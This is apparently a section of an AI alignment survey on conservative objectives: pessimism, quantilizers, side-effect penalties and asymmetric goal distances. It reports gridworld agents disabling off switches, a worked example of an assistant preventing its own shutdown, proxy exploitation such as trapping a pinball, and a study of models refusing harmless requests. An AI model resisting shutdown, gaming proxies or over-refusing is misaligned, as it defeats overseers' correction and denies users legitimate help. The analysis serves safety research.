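Pessimism rules out unfamiliar options whether they are good or bad. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the goal itself. In the paper's example, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt and never thinks of lava. Reward functions that punish lava and ones that ignore it would have produced the same behavior in the tests, so the robot treats both as possible, plans for the worst and goes around the lava. The paper points out that the robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold" for the same reason.

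If the new supplier really is worth 9, the pessimistic assistant loses the office a point every week. It never orders from the new supplier, so it never gets the evidence that would change its estimate. Some methods even give everything outside the data the lowest possible reward, as *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes. One remedy is to let the assistant ask a human. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) analyze an idealized agent that plans for the worst case but can hand decisions to a human mentor. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and hands over decisions less and less often.

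Pessimism also relies on an uncertainty estimate that must be accurate where data are scarce, which is where it is hardest to check. When the estimate is good, the penalty mostly fades as data accumulate. In a simulation in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026), scoring by μ − 0.75σ instead of μ cut the use of a poorly covered action from 49% to 23% with the least data and from 2% to 0.1% with the most. Between those two settings, the gain in performance fell from 0.053 to 0.004.

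In other cases the estimate measures the wrong thing. *UBP2* (2026) rewarded simulated robots for uncertainty during training, to encourage exploration, and then tried penalizing it at test time. Performance fell substantially on most tasks, perhaps because the uncertainty showed where there was more to learn rather than where there was danger. Yu and colleagues found that a larger network, which reproduced the reward model's features more accurately, was worse at catching bad answers because it also reproduced the features of unfamiliar answers well. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) warns that its estimates, which it calibrates on data like the training data, may become unreliable once optimization moves the policy far from that data. A separate problem, reported in *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), is that more conservative training on fixed data can amplify reward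 hacking when training later continues on the model's own outputs.

### A decision rule built on a distance

A pessimistic method is a decision rule that makes a choice based on a belief about one goal, whereas a distance measures the gap between two goals. The method often uses a distance, which can be symmetric. In Zhu and colleagues' method, the confidence set contains all weights within a fixed distance of the estimate, and errors in opposite directions count equally. The asymmetry comes from taking the minimum over this set. Taking the maximum instead would give an optimistic rule of the kind researchers use for exploration.

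In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) penalize answers by their Mahalanobis distance from typical ones. This distance adjusts for how much typical answers vary in each direction, and it is the same for opposite deviations. They prove that the penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective, so wanting a cautious system is not by itself a reason to want an asymmetric distance.

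A pessimistic score that never exceeds the true value has a largest overvaluation of zero, so its one-way distance from the intended goal is zero, however much it undervalues. A symmetric distance would count that deliberate undervaluation as error. RAD's measure is also one-way. Chittepu and colleagues say it isn't a distance because it isn't symmetric, but with equal weights it is a quasi-metric, since it satisfies the triangle inequality and is zero in both directions only for identical distributions. However, it compares the costs of two policies rather than two goals.

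Pessimism also has the zero-point problem. Suppose one plausible reward function scores the usual supplier at 2 and the new one at 10, and another scores them at 8 and 7. The usual supplier's worst score is 2 and the new one's is 7, so the assistant picks the new supplier. If each reward function is shifted so that the usual supplier scores 0, the preferences stay the same, but the new supplier now scores 8 and −1. Its worst score is below 0, so the assistant stays with the usual supplier. Reward models that learn from comparisons are especially prone to this because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. PET avoids the problem by measuring every score relative to the reference policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points for their robot and got the best results with its average behavior in the training environment, but they expected the right choice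 to depend on the situation.

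## Limits on optimization and side effects

Pessimistic methods change the scores but still choose whichever option scores highest. Other proposals leave the learned goal as it is and limit how hard the system pursues it, or how much else it changes along the way. Such a limit can guard against doing too much, doing too little or both. Which of these it guards against affects, among other things, whether the system lets people switch it off.

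### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper presented in 2016. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as how often a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by its learned goal and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches maximizing the learned goal over all the actions the person might take.

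Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a short proof that this limits harm. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest to fill the gap, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

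Now let c(a) = R-hat(a) − R(a) be the hidden cost of an action, the amount by which the learned goal overvalues it. If c(a) is never negative, one can multiply both sides by it and add up over all actions:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = E_D[c]/q.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the orders the office manager might place would be a disaster, with a hidden cost of 1, so the base cost is 0.001. With q = 0.01, the expected hidden cost is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. The worst case occurs when the learned goal ranks every disastrous order in the top 1%, so that they make up a tenth of the orders the quantilizer picks from. If a disastrous order ranked first, a maximizer would place it every time.

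Taylor also proved that no strategy can do better under these conditions. If designers know only that the base distribution has a low average hidden cost, any strategy that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under that distribution risks a larger loss, because that action may carry all the hidden cost. Among the strategies that stay within this limit, the quantilizer scores highest by the learned goal because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows. Still, a 10% chance of disaster is hardly safe, so the bound is reassuring only if the base distribution is much safer than designers need the system to be.

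### Harm done and benefit forgone

The cap on an action's probability applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If the manager would think of a certain excellent supplier in only one week out of 10,000, a 0.01-quantilizer uses that supplier at most 1% of the time, however high its score under the learned goal. If the supplier would save the office 1,000 points, the assistant forgoes at least 990 of them on average, a loss that Taylor's bound does not cover.

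The proof also requires the hidden cost to be non-negative, so the learned goal may overvalue actions but never undervalue them. Suppose instead that 99% of the manager's usual orders are each 1 point better than the learned goal indicates, and 1% are 99 points worse. The average hidden cost over the base distribution is then zero. But if the bad orders rank highest, a 0.01-quantilizer picks only from them and loses 99 points every time. Carey shows that this is the worst that can happen here. If actions can be up to b points better than they look, the guarantee weakens by b(1 − q)/q, which is 99 for b = 1 and q = 0.01.

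Carey also analyzes the opposite case, where actions can be much better than they look but only slightly worse. Plain maximization or plain imitation then gives a better guarantee than any quantilizer in between. If the errors have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has a guarantee. So quantilization specifically addresses overvaluation.

Carey's experiments only partly matched the theory. Carey gave systems a flawed proxy and several hundred to several thousand human demonstrations for each of three simulated tasks. The proxies rewarded a car for moving right when it had to reach the top of a hill, a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a pinball player for its score, which it could raise endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximizer exploited the proxy in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. But a quantilizer clearly beat imitation only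 in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the one task where the theorem applied. Carey's systems had to learn the distribution from samples, which adds errors that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Where the trusted distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected any of them, while hard optimization might select only from the bad ones. But the paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution comes from.

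The usual proposal is to have a quantilizer sample from an imitation of trusted people, but Cohen and colleagues' objection to KL penalties applies here too. If the imitator gives a 0.5% probability to buying from an unlicensed dealer, which the manager would never do, a 0.01-quantilizer may do so up to half the time.

MIRI acknowledges that repeated decisions are another weakness. Suppose the manager places an oversized order in 10% of weeks, independently each week, and the office can afford one or two in a row but not three. The manager then has a 0.1% chance of ruining the budget in any given three weeks. A 0.1-quantilizer that decides each week separately may place an oversized order every week, which is certain to ruin the budget. Over n decisions, the factor of 1/q becomes (1/q)ⁿ. Applying the quantilizer once to whole plans avoids this, but the number of possible plans grows very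 quickly with their length.

People disagree about how close anyone is to building a quantilizer. In a reply to a reader, an author at the research organization Forethought calls training one an open problem. A commenter on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* thinks one can be assembled from existing parts by sampling many answers from a trusted language model, scoring them with a reward model, and keeping one from the top fraction. Both can be right, because choosing among a model's samples is easier than training a model to quantilize on its own.

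The same commenter describes best-of-N selection as simpler than quantilization and nearly as good. It has a similar cap. An answer can be chosen only if it appears among the N samples, so it is at most N times as likely to be chosen as it is to come up in a single draw. Choosing the best of 100 answers therefore has the same cap as a 0.01-quantilizer.

A KL penalty is looser than a quantilizer's cap. A 0.01-quantilizer can make no action more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so its reverse KL from that distribution is at most ln(100), or about 4.6. But a policy that raises one action's probability from one in a million to 30%, and scales down the rest, has a reverse KL of only 3.5, although that action has become 300,000 times as likely. The quantilizer's cap limits how much more often the system does something than the trusted people would, but not how much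 less often. A quantilizer with q below 1 drops some of their usual behavior altogether, which makes its forward KL infinite.

### Penalties for side effects

Quantilizers limit which actions a system takes. A side-effect penalty instead limits what those actions do to the rest of the world, including parts that the designers never mentioned. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast a robot that breaks a vase because the vase is in its way with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both effects are irreversible, but only the second is needed for the task. Their agents therefore receive

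task reward − β · d(s; b),

where s is the current situation, b is a baseline situation for comparison and β sets the strength of the penalty. A suitable β makes it worth walking around the vase and still worth breaking the eggs.

For d, they propose relative reachability. Let reach(s, x) be how easily the agent can get from s to another situation x. It is the highest achievable average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the trip takes, so it is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. Then

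d(s; b) = (1/n) Σ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0),

where the sum runs over all n situations x. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. Gains count for nothing.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which replaces situations with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most that the agent could expect to earn by the i-th of these if it takes action a in situation s and then pursues that reward alone. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

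P(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximizes

R-hat(s, a) − λ · P(s, a)/scale(s).

The scale can be the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), which makes the penalty a share of what the agent could achieve after doing nothing. The absolute value makes gains in ability count as much as losses.

The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble the intended goal. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough to stop an agent from irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner. Their explanation is that an agent's ability to pursue one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to pursue others. Damage to a factory's equipment, for example, makes it harder to make almost anything there, including what the designers wanted.

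### Losses only, or changes in either direction

It seems odd to penalize an agent for becoming more capable of pursuing the intended goal, and Turner and colleagues concede that the choice looks confusing at first. Their reason is that designers must also stay able to correct the agent. Take three auxiliary goals for the office assistant: keeping paper in stock, keeping toner in stock and keeping the storeroom tidy. Leaving out the scaling, the two kinds of penalty come out like this:

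| Action | Abilities after doing nothing | Abilities after the action | Penalty on losses | Penalty on any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage the shelves | 10, 8, 5 | 6, 5, 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Find a second paper supplier | 10, 8, 5 | 12, 8, 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Prevent its own shutdown | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 8, 5 | 0 | 23 |

An assistant that has been shut down can't pursue any goal. Compared with being shut down, preventing the shutdown increases its ability to pursue every goal, so a penalty only on lost abilities doesn't discourage it. A penalty on changes in either direction discourages it more than any other action in the table.

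Turner and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, returning a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The researchers also changed one feature of AUP at a time to see which mattered.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
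|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, penalizing losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP without a model of the world | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
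| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The second row is the clearest evidence about direction, because that agent differs from full AUP only in ignoring gains. It failed only one test, in which it disabled its off switch and so prevented its own correction.

But counting gains wasn't enough. The agent without a model also penalized changes in both directions, yet it still disabled the switch. It looked only one step ahead, and after doing nothing for one step it could still disable the switch on the next. With a discount factor of 0.996 and a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every step that the agent stays on, disabling the switch at once is worth 250 and waiting one step is worth 249. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give 250. Raising λ above 1 made this agent leave the switch alone, but at that setting an agent also stops finishing its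 tasks, because finishing ends the episode and removes all its other abilities.

Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar off-switch test and got the same result when they compared the agent with one that had never acted. For both relative reachability and attainable utility, the versions that penalized only losses disabled the switch and the versions that penalized any change did not. But they report three results that complicate the picture:

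- When they used the starting state as the baseline, every penalty kept the agent from disabling the switch, including those on losses. Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent had failed its version of the test, so the details of the setup matter.
- The pattern didn't appear in another gridworld, where interruption leaves the agent stuck in place rather than ending the episode.
- A simpler one-way measure, which penalizes only the difficulty of getting back to the baseline situation, left the switch alone with either baseline. An agent that has escaped shutdown evidently can't easily return to the situation in which it was shut down.

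So a one-way penalty can protect the off switch if it counts the right kind of loss. But this simpler measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible step, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without further penalty.

The vase test shows an advantage of ignoring gains. An agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase is broken in that world, so a penalty on any change keeps applying while the vase is intact. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, agents with such penalties collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Agents left the vase safe when the penalty was a version of relative reachability that counted only losses and ignored how long it takes to reach a state, because taking the vase off the belt had made nothing unreachable.

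Krakovna and colleagues also note that a penalty on any change can hinder improvements that people want, as with the second supplier in the office example. A compromise would be a penalty of, say, 1 per unit of ability lost and 0.2 per unit gained. The total penalty would then be 0.4 for the supplier and 4.6 for preventing the shutdown. Their general formula allows this, but their experiments covered only the two simpler options.

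All of these are early experiments with tiny worlds. Krakovna and colleagues also chose each penalty's strength by the agent's true performance, which designers of a real system wouldn't be able to see. Their results show that a certain incentive can arise, but give little idea of how often it would arise in a system people use. The main obstacle to larger tests is computing the penalties. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out that AUP requires an optimal value for every auxiliary reward, doesn't determine λ, and doesn't guarantee any limit on how often violations occur. Their own method applies the penalty on changes in either direction to language-model agents. It replaces those values with scores from several overseers and adjusts the penalty's strength in response to the violations observed.

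### What counts as doing nothing

A side-effect penalty also needs a baseline, and choosing the wrong one can do as much harm as getting the direction wrong. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines.

The starting state is the simplest baseline for measuring side effects, but the world also changes without the agent's help. In a gridworld sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties measured against the starting state took it off the belt to prevent the customer from eating it.

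Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted solves this problem, since the customer eats the sushi there too. But it also leads the agent to undo its own good work, as with the vase.

The third option, stepwise inaction, resets the baseline at each step to what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the rescue is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back. Since an action may have effects only later, the agent has to simulate the futures with and without the action for some time ahead. With this baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both passed the sushi, vase and crate tests.

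The stepwise inaction baseline works poorly when doing nothing is harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill, so the agent is not penalized for spilling the coffee while driving.

A penalty on any change has a further problem in such cases. Suppose a pipe bursts above the storeroom, and the flood will destroy everything the assistant works with unless it calls a plumber. Its abilities will be 0, 0 and 0 if it does nothing, and 10, 8 and 5 if it calls the plumber. These are the same numbers as for preventing its own shutdown, so the penalty is again 23. A penalty on losses is zero in both cases. Both formulas score a welcome rescue the same as unwelcome resistance to shutdown, because the difference depends on what people want, and the penalties were designed to work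 without that information.

Designers could add the asymmetry through their choice of baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as the default for a car, and an office assistant's default could be the normal maintenance routine. The assistant could then call a plumber without penalty, and could still accept being shut down if the routine includes that. But such defaults are hard to define for most tasks, and each one requires some of the detailed specification the method was meant to avoid. Moving the baseline can also turn a gain into a loss, as can moving the zero point for overvaluation.

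The passivity these penalties cause may be acceptable while designers are still correcting a system's goal. Turner and colleagues treat design as a repeated process in which people give an agent a reward function, see what it does and revise it. Designers can correct an assistant that fails to call a plumber, but one that resists revision can go on doing badly indefinitely. This argument is much weaker for systems whose job is to respond to emergencies.

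### Aiming for a range

Goals themselves can also have an upper limit. An assistant told to keep at least ten reams of paper in stock has a satisficing goal, meaning a minimum to reach, and 5,000 reams meet it just as well. MIRI mentions a worse possibility, that such a system might build a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to reach a minimum. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximize, removes this option by making the target an equality. The agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal a given value, called its aspiration, so an excess is as much a failure as a shortfall.

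The agent can always match its target in expectation if its model of the world is correct and the target lies between the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. It could do so by randomizing between the two extremes, but SatisfIA's researchers point out that this would be dangerous. An agent tasked with restoring the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level might toss a weighted coin between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

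Their algorithm therefore uses less extreme actions. At each step it picks one action that would fall short of the target and one that would exceed it, then randomizes between them so that the average equals the target. After seeing the result, it sets a new target for the remaining steps. If the office wants ten reams on average, the assistant could order 12 with probability 1/3 and 9 with probability 2/3. It could also order 50 with probability 1/5 and nothing otherwise. Both plans average ten, but the variance is 2 for the first and 400 for the second. Because both meet the target, the designers have to add a preference for the steadier plan.

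*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to ranges and to several quantities at once. Its example is an instruction to buy ten apples or oranges in any combination for at most one euro each. The limits can be one-sided where that makes more sense. An office could require at least a 95% chance that the printer has paper and at most a 5% chance that the assistant overspends, and accept better results on either.

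Dima and colleagues see the main advantage of keeping a quantity within a range as the freedom to choose among a great many policies by other criteria, since usually only one policy, or a few similar ones, maximizes the quantity. They suggest staying close to a default policy, or avoiding situations from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable. They advise against optimizing these safety criteria to the limit, since that could recreate the original problem. Instead, they recommend that the agent choose partly at random, using the criteria to make safer actions more likely.

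A range protects only the quantities it covers. An assistant with a target for paper but none for toner can still run out of toner or overstock it. The guarantee applies only to averages, and it assumes a correct model of a finite world in which no situation ever recurs. An upper limit is also a drawback when more would be better, so the method is a poor fit for goals such as curing as many patients as possible.

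### Loss-averse utilities

A softer approach still treats more as better but gives each further gain less value. Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AI systems does this through diminishing marginal utility. Unlike a quantilizer, such a system still maximizes expected utility.

For example, suppose that the system converts each score x into ln(x + 1) if x is positive and into 1 − exp(−x) if it is negative. A gain of 2 then becomes 1.1, and a loss of 2 becomes −6.4. If the assistant adds the converted scores for paper and toner, a loss of 2 on one cancels a gain of nearly 600 on the other. The same conversion makes the assistant prefer a certain 3 points to a coin toss between 0 and 10, although the coin toss averages 5 points.

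This is a sign asymmetry in results rather than in errors about the goal. A shortfall below zero counts for more than an equal surplus, whether or not the learned goal's score for either is correct. The asymmetry also depends entirely on where zero is.

With only one objective and no uncertainty, the conversion doesn't change which option the assistant chooses, because the curve always rises and the highest score stays the highest. If its only objective were to have more paper, the assistant would still fill the storeroom. It would order less only if filling the storeroom hurt something else it measures, such as the budget, or if a larger order carried more risk.

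## The argument for an asymmetric distance, premise by premise

The case for sign asymmetry rests on four premises:

1. Errors between goals have a direction. A learned goal can miss by too much or by too little.
2. One of these directions is reliably worse than the other.
3. The further the learned goal is from the intended one, the more harm it does.
4. The distance itself should reflect the difference in harm.

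If all four are true, a good distance should count an error in the worse direction for more than an equal error in the other. The premises sound like common sense, but none of them holds without qualification. (Role asymmetry doesn't need this argument.)

### Do errors between goals have a direction?

An error about a single option has a direction. For example, an assistant that scores an overfull storeroom at 12 instead of 4 has scored it too high. The direction of an error in a whole goal is harder to identify, especially when the goal leaves something out.

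*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes such omissions. In its example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the scores on these four attributes. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers give the system a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement.

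Suppose that the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and can't fall below zero. As the system optimizes the proxy, it could go through these stages:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy is a good guide. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this using sensitivity, the utility gained from a little more of an attribute divided by how much of the limited resource it uses up. Here the sensitivity of an attribute is 1 divided by twice its score. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity, so the designers would want attention to shift toward revenue. By the end diversity has the higher sensitivity, but the proxy still favors revenue.

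So a goal that contains too little has produced too much revenue and too little well-being. More generally, in their model, if optimizing the proxy settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

That need not be harmful. If gaining one unit of revenue always meant losing one unit of well-being, and the designers valued them equally, the system could sacrifice all the well-being without reducing the designers' utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that heavy optimization is sure to do harm under two conditions. Loosely, the conditions are that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

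The zero-point problem arises here too, because the direction of the error depends on how the scores are scaled. The proxy leaves out two scores that are never negative, so in raw numbers it never overvalues anything. But if the best state by each goal scores 1 and the worst scores 0, the final state scores 1 by the proxy and only 0.71 by true utility, so the proxy overvalues it by 0.29.

Goals that err upward on one thing and downward on another raise a further difficulty. Suppose the office cares equally about paper and toner, with a weight of 1 on each, and the assistant has learned a weight of 2 for paper and 1 for toner. It seems to care too much about paper. But halving both weights, to 1 and 0.5, makes the same error look like caring too little about toner, without changing any of the assistant's decisions. Adding up the signed errors doesn't settle the matter either, because with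 weights of 1.5 and 0.5 they cancel to zero even though the assistant cares three times as much about paper as about toner.

The first premise is therefore true of a particular quantity measured from an agreed zero. Any asymmetric distance between whole goals also needs a rule for combining errors in both directions.

### Is one direction reliably worse?

Language models that handle dangerous requests offer a test, because they can fail in two opposite ways. They can refuse harmless requests, or they can comply with harmful ones. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both failures in 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models are well behind today's best, but the comparison is still useful. These are some of the results on OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes harmless requests worded so that they look dangerous:

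| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Some of these comparisons don't depend on which failure is worse. Qwen did better than Llama and Airavata on both measures, so it ranks above them under any weighting. The choice among the remaining three models, DeepSeek, Qwen and Falcon, does depend on the weights.

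Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, and suppose that one unsafe answer is c times as bad as one needless refusal. The expected cost per request is then

(1 − h) · (share of harmless requests refused) + h · c · (share of harmful requests answered unsafely).

If 1% of requests are harmful, DeepSeek has the lowest cost when c is below about 1.8, Falcon has the lowest when c is above about 5,400, and Qwen has the lowest in between. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful, an unsafe answer must be about 183 times as bad as a refusal before Qwen beats DeepSeek. So even people who agree that unsafe answers are much worse could reasonably choose different models for different users. (The refusal rates would also be lower for ordinary requests. On BOLD, a set of harmless prompts based on Wikipedia, Llama-3-8B refused 2.8%.)

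Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two rates across the 21 models (−0.03), and concluded that a model's refusal rate essentially doesn't predict how easily it gives harmful answers. This is evidence against treating caution as a single scale from too little to too much. It doesn't rule out a tradeoff within each model, though. More capable models may do better on both, which would hide the tradeoff in a comparison across models.

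One model can err in both directions on the same subject. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, its highest rate for any group. It also gave unsafe answers to 0.19% of hostile prompts about Jewish people, compared with 0.04% of hostile prompts about Muslims.

Weighting unsafe answers more heavily also faces a practical obstacle. Hasan and Biswas used two language models to judge the answers. Their ratings largely matched on needless refusals but often differed on unsafe compliance. Unsafe compliance, which most designers would weight more, is therefore harder to measure reliably than needless refusal, and a large weight would magnify the disagreement.

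In other tasks, doing too little is worse than doing too much, as it was for the classifier that could miss a case of pneumonia. If a system that decides when to launch a lifeboat to rescue a swimmer launches it five minutes earlier than necessary, it wastes fuel, but if it launches five minutes after the last safe moment, the swimmer drowns.

Extreme caution isn't inherently safer either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that might, in the worst case, destroy any amount of something its proxy omits for a tiny gain on the proxy. The only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch the robot off immediately, but then it achieves nothing. Their model assumes that the world then stays as it was, but if a lifeboat system is switched off, a swimmer in trouble may drown.

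The premise is easier to defend if "direction" refers to valuation instead of quantity. Whether a system launches too early or too late, it has overvalued the option it chose relative to the best one. When there are many options, random overvaluations do more damage than random undervaluations, for the same reasons that false positives in a reward are so harmful. But with only two options the difference disappears, since overvaluing waiting by 5 points and undervaluing launching by 5 points lead to the same decision. It is therefore defensible to claim that overvaluation is usually worse when there are many options, but this is different from claiming that doing too much is worse than doing too little, which depends on the task.

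### Does harm grow with distance?

A goal that is almost right might do more harm than one that has nothing to do with what people want. Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering, calls such cases "near misses" in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. For example, during the 2016 US presidential campaign, an aide asked whether an email urging a campaign chairman to change his password was genuine. A colleague meant to type that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the account. Either a correct reply or gibberish would have prevented this.

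Tomasik describes two ways in which a very powerful AI system could narrowly miss its intended goal. In one, the system has a perfect representation of human values, but an error reverses the sign, so it pursues the worst outcome instead of the best. In the other, people ask for a universe full of happy minds, but the system's concept of happiness is slightly wrong, so it creates minds with severe mental illness. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to create either outcome deliberately.

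Whether these are counterexamples depends on the distance. Yudkowsky (2017), in *hyperexistential separation*, also worries about reversed signs, and describes the two systems as close in "design space", meaning that a small change to one produces the other. By a distance between reward functions, though, they are as far apart as possible. The second case is harder to dismiss, as some invented numbers show. Let the intended goal score a universe of happy minds at 100, one of mentally ill minds at −20, one of paperclips at 0 and one of torment at −100. Three systems have learned different goals:

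| Learned goal | Its scores, in the same order | EPIC distance | What it brings about | True value | Largest overvaluation, 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly wrong idea of happiness | 99, 100, 0, −100 | 0.33 | Mentally ill minds | −20 | 0.6 |
| Paperclips only | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.69 | Paperclips | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reversed sign | −100, 20, 0, 100 | 1 | Torment | −100 | 1 |

The EPIC distance correctly puts the reversed goal furthest away, but it puts the near miss closer than the paperclip goal, even though the near miss does more harm. The largest overvaluation, a one-way distance, ranks all three correctly. This is partly luck, because the largest overvaluation sets an upper limit on the harm but can be large even when the harm is small, as happened with goals A and B among the four suppliers.

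One reply to Tomasik is that near misses of this severity are very unlikely. A system needs about as much information about human values to aim at the worst possible outcome as to aim at the best, so developers who can't yet specify the best probably won't hit the worst by accident. Yudkowsky likewise calls fates worse than extinction a much smaller target than extinction. The forum post *why are we so complacent about ai hell* argues that preventing such fates is comparatively easy, just as it is easier at a shooting range to avoid killing bystanders than to hit the center of the target.

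This reply concerns how likely the outcome is, not how bad it would be, so it doesn't restore the premise. It also applies poorly to a system with a reversed sign, which already has the information. In the case of the mentally ill minds, nothing aims at suffering. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes a less exotic version, in which a system learns human values from history and gives too much weight to values that excused suffering. For example, some Victorians opposed anesthesia in childbirth because they feared it caused improper dreams.

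Tomasik raises a better objection, which is that unrelated goals may not be harmless. A paperclip maximizer could run simulations full of suffering minds if they were useful to it, whereas a near miss, a system that learned almost the right values, might at least have learned that torture is bad. Tomasik therefore has no firm view on which kind of system would cause more suffering overall. If near misses are the only concern, the risk is low when nobody tries to give AI systems human values or when the attempt succeeds perfectly, and it is highest somewhere in between.

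Yudkowsky's remedy is to deliberately move the learned goal further from the intended one. He proposes that early systems not represent human values in full, and that people who label outcomes for them give "dead" and "worse than dead" the same label. A system trained this way can't distinguish a universe of paperclips from one of torment. This is an error under any distance that counts lost distinctions. But if the sign of its goal were reversed, the system would have no particular reason to choose torment.

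*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a more mundane counterexample, without reversed signs or conscious machines. It studies learned rewards that confuse what people want for its own sake with what they want as a step toward something else. Its example has three situations. In the first, the agent gets no reward and usually has to wait a long time before it can leave. The second is a stepping stone, where the agent loses 1 point for each step it spends there. The third is the real goal, where the agent gets a large reward and returns to the start.

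Suppose the large reward is 100, the chance of leaving the first situation is 1% per step, and the learned reward is correct except that it gives the stepping stone 5 points instead of −1. The average reward per step is then:

| Policy | Intended goal | Learned goal |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the first situation | 0 | 0 |
| Stay on the stepping stone | −1 | 5 |
| Keep going to the real goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |

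The agent stays on the stepping stone forever, which is the worst it could do under the intended goal. Yet the EPIC distance between the two rewards is only 0.03 when the three situations have equal weight. If we instead compare whole policies on the 0-to-1 scale, the largest overvaluation is 1, the maximum, because the worst policy under the intended goal is the best under the learned goal.

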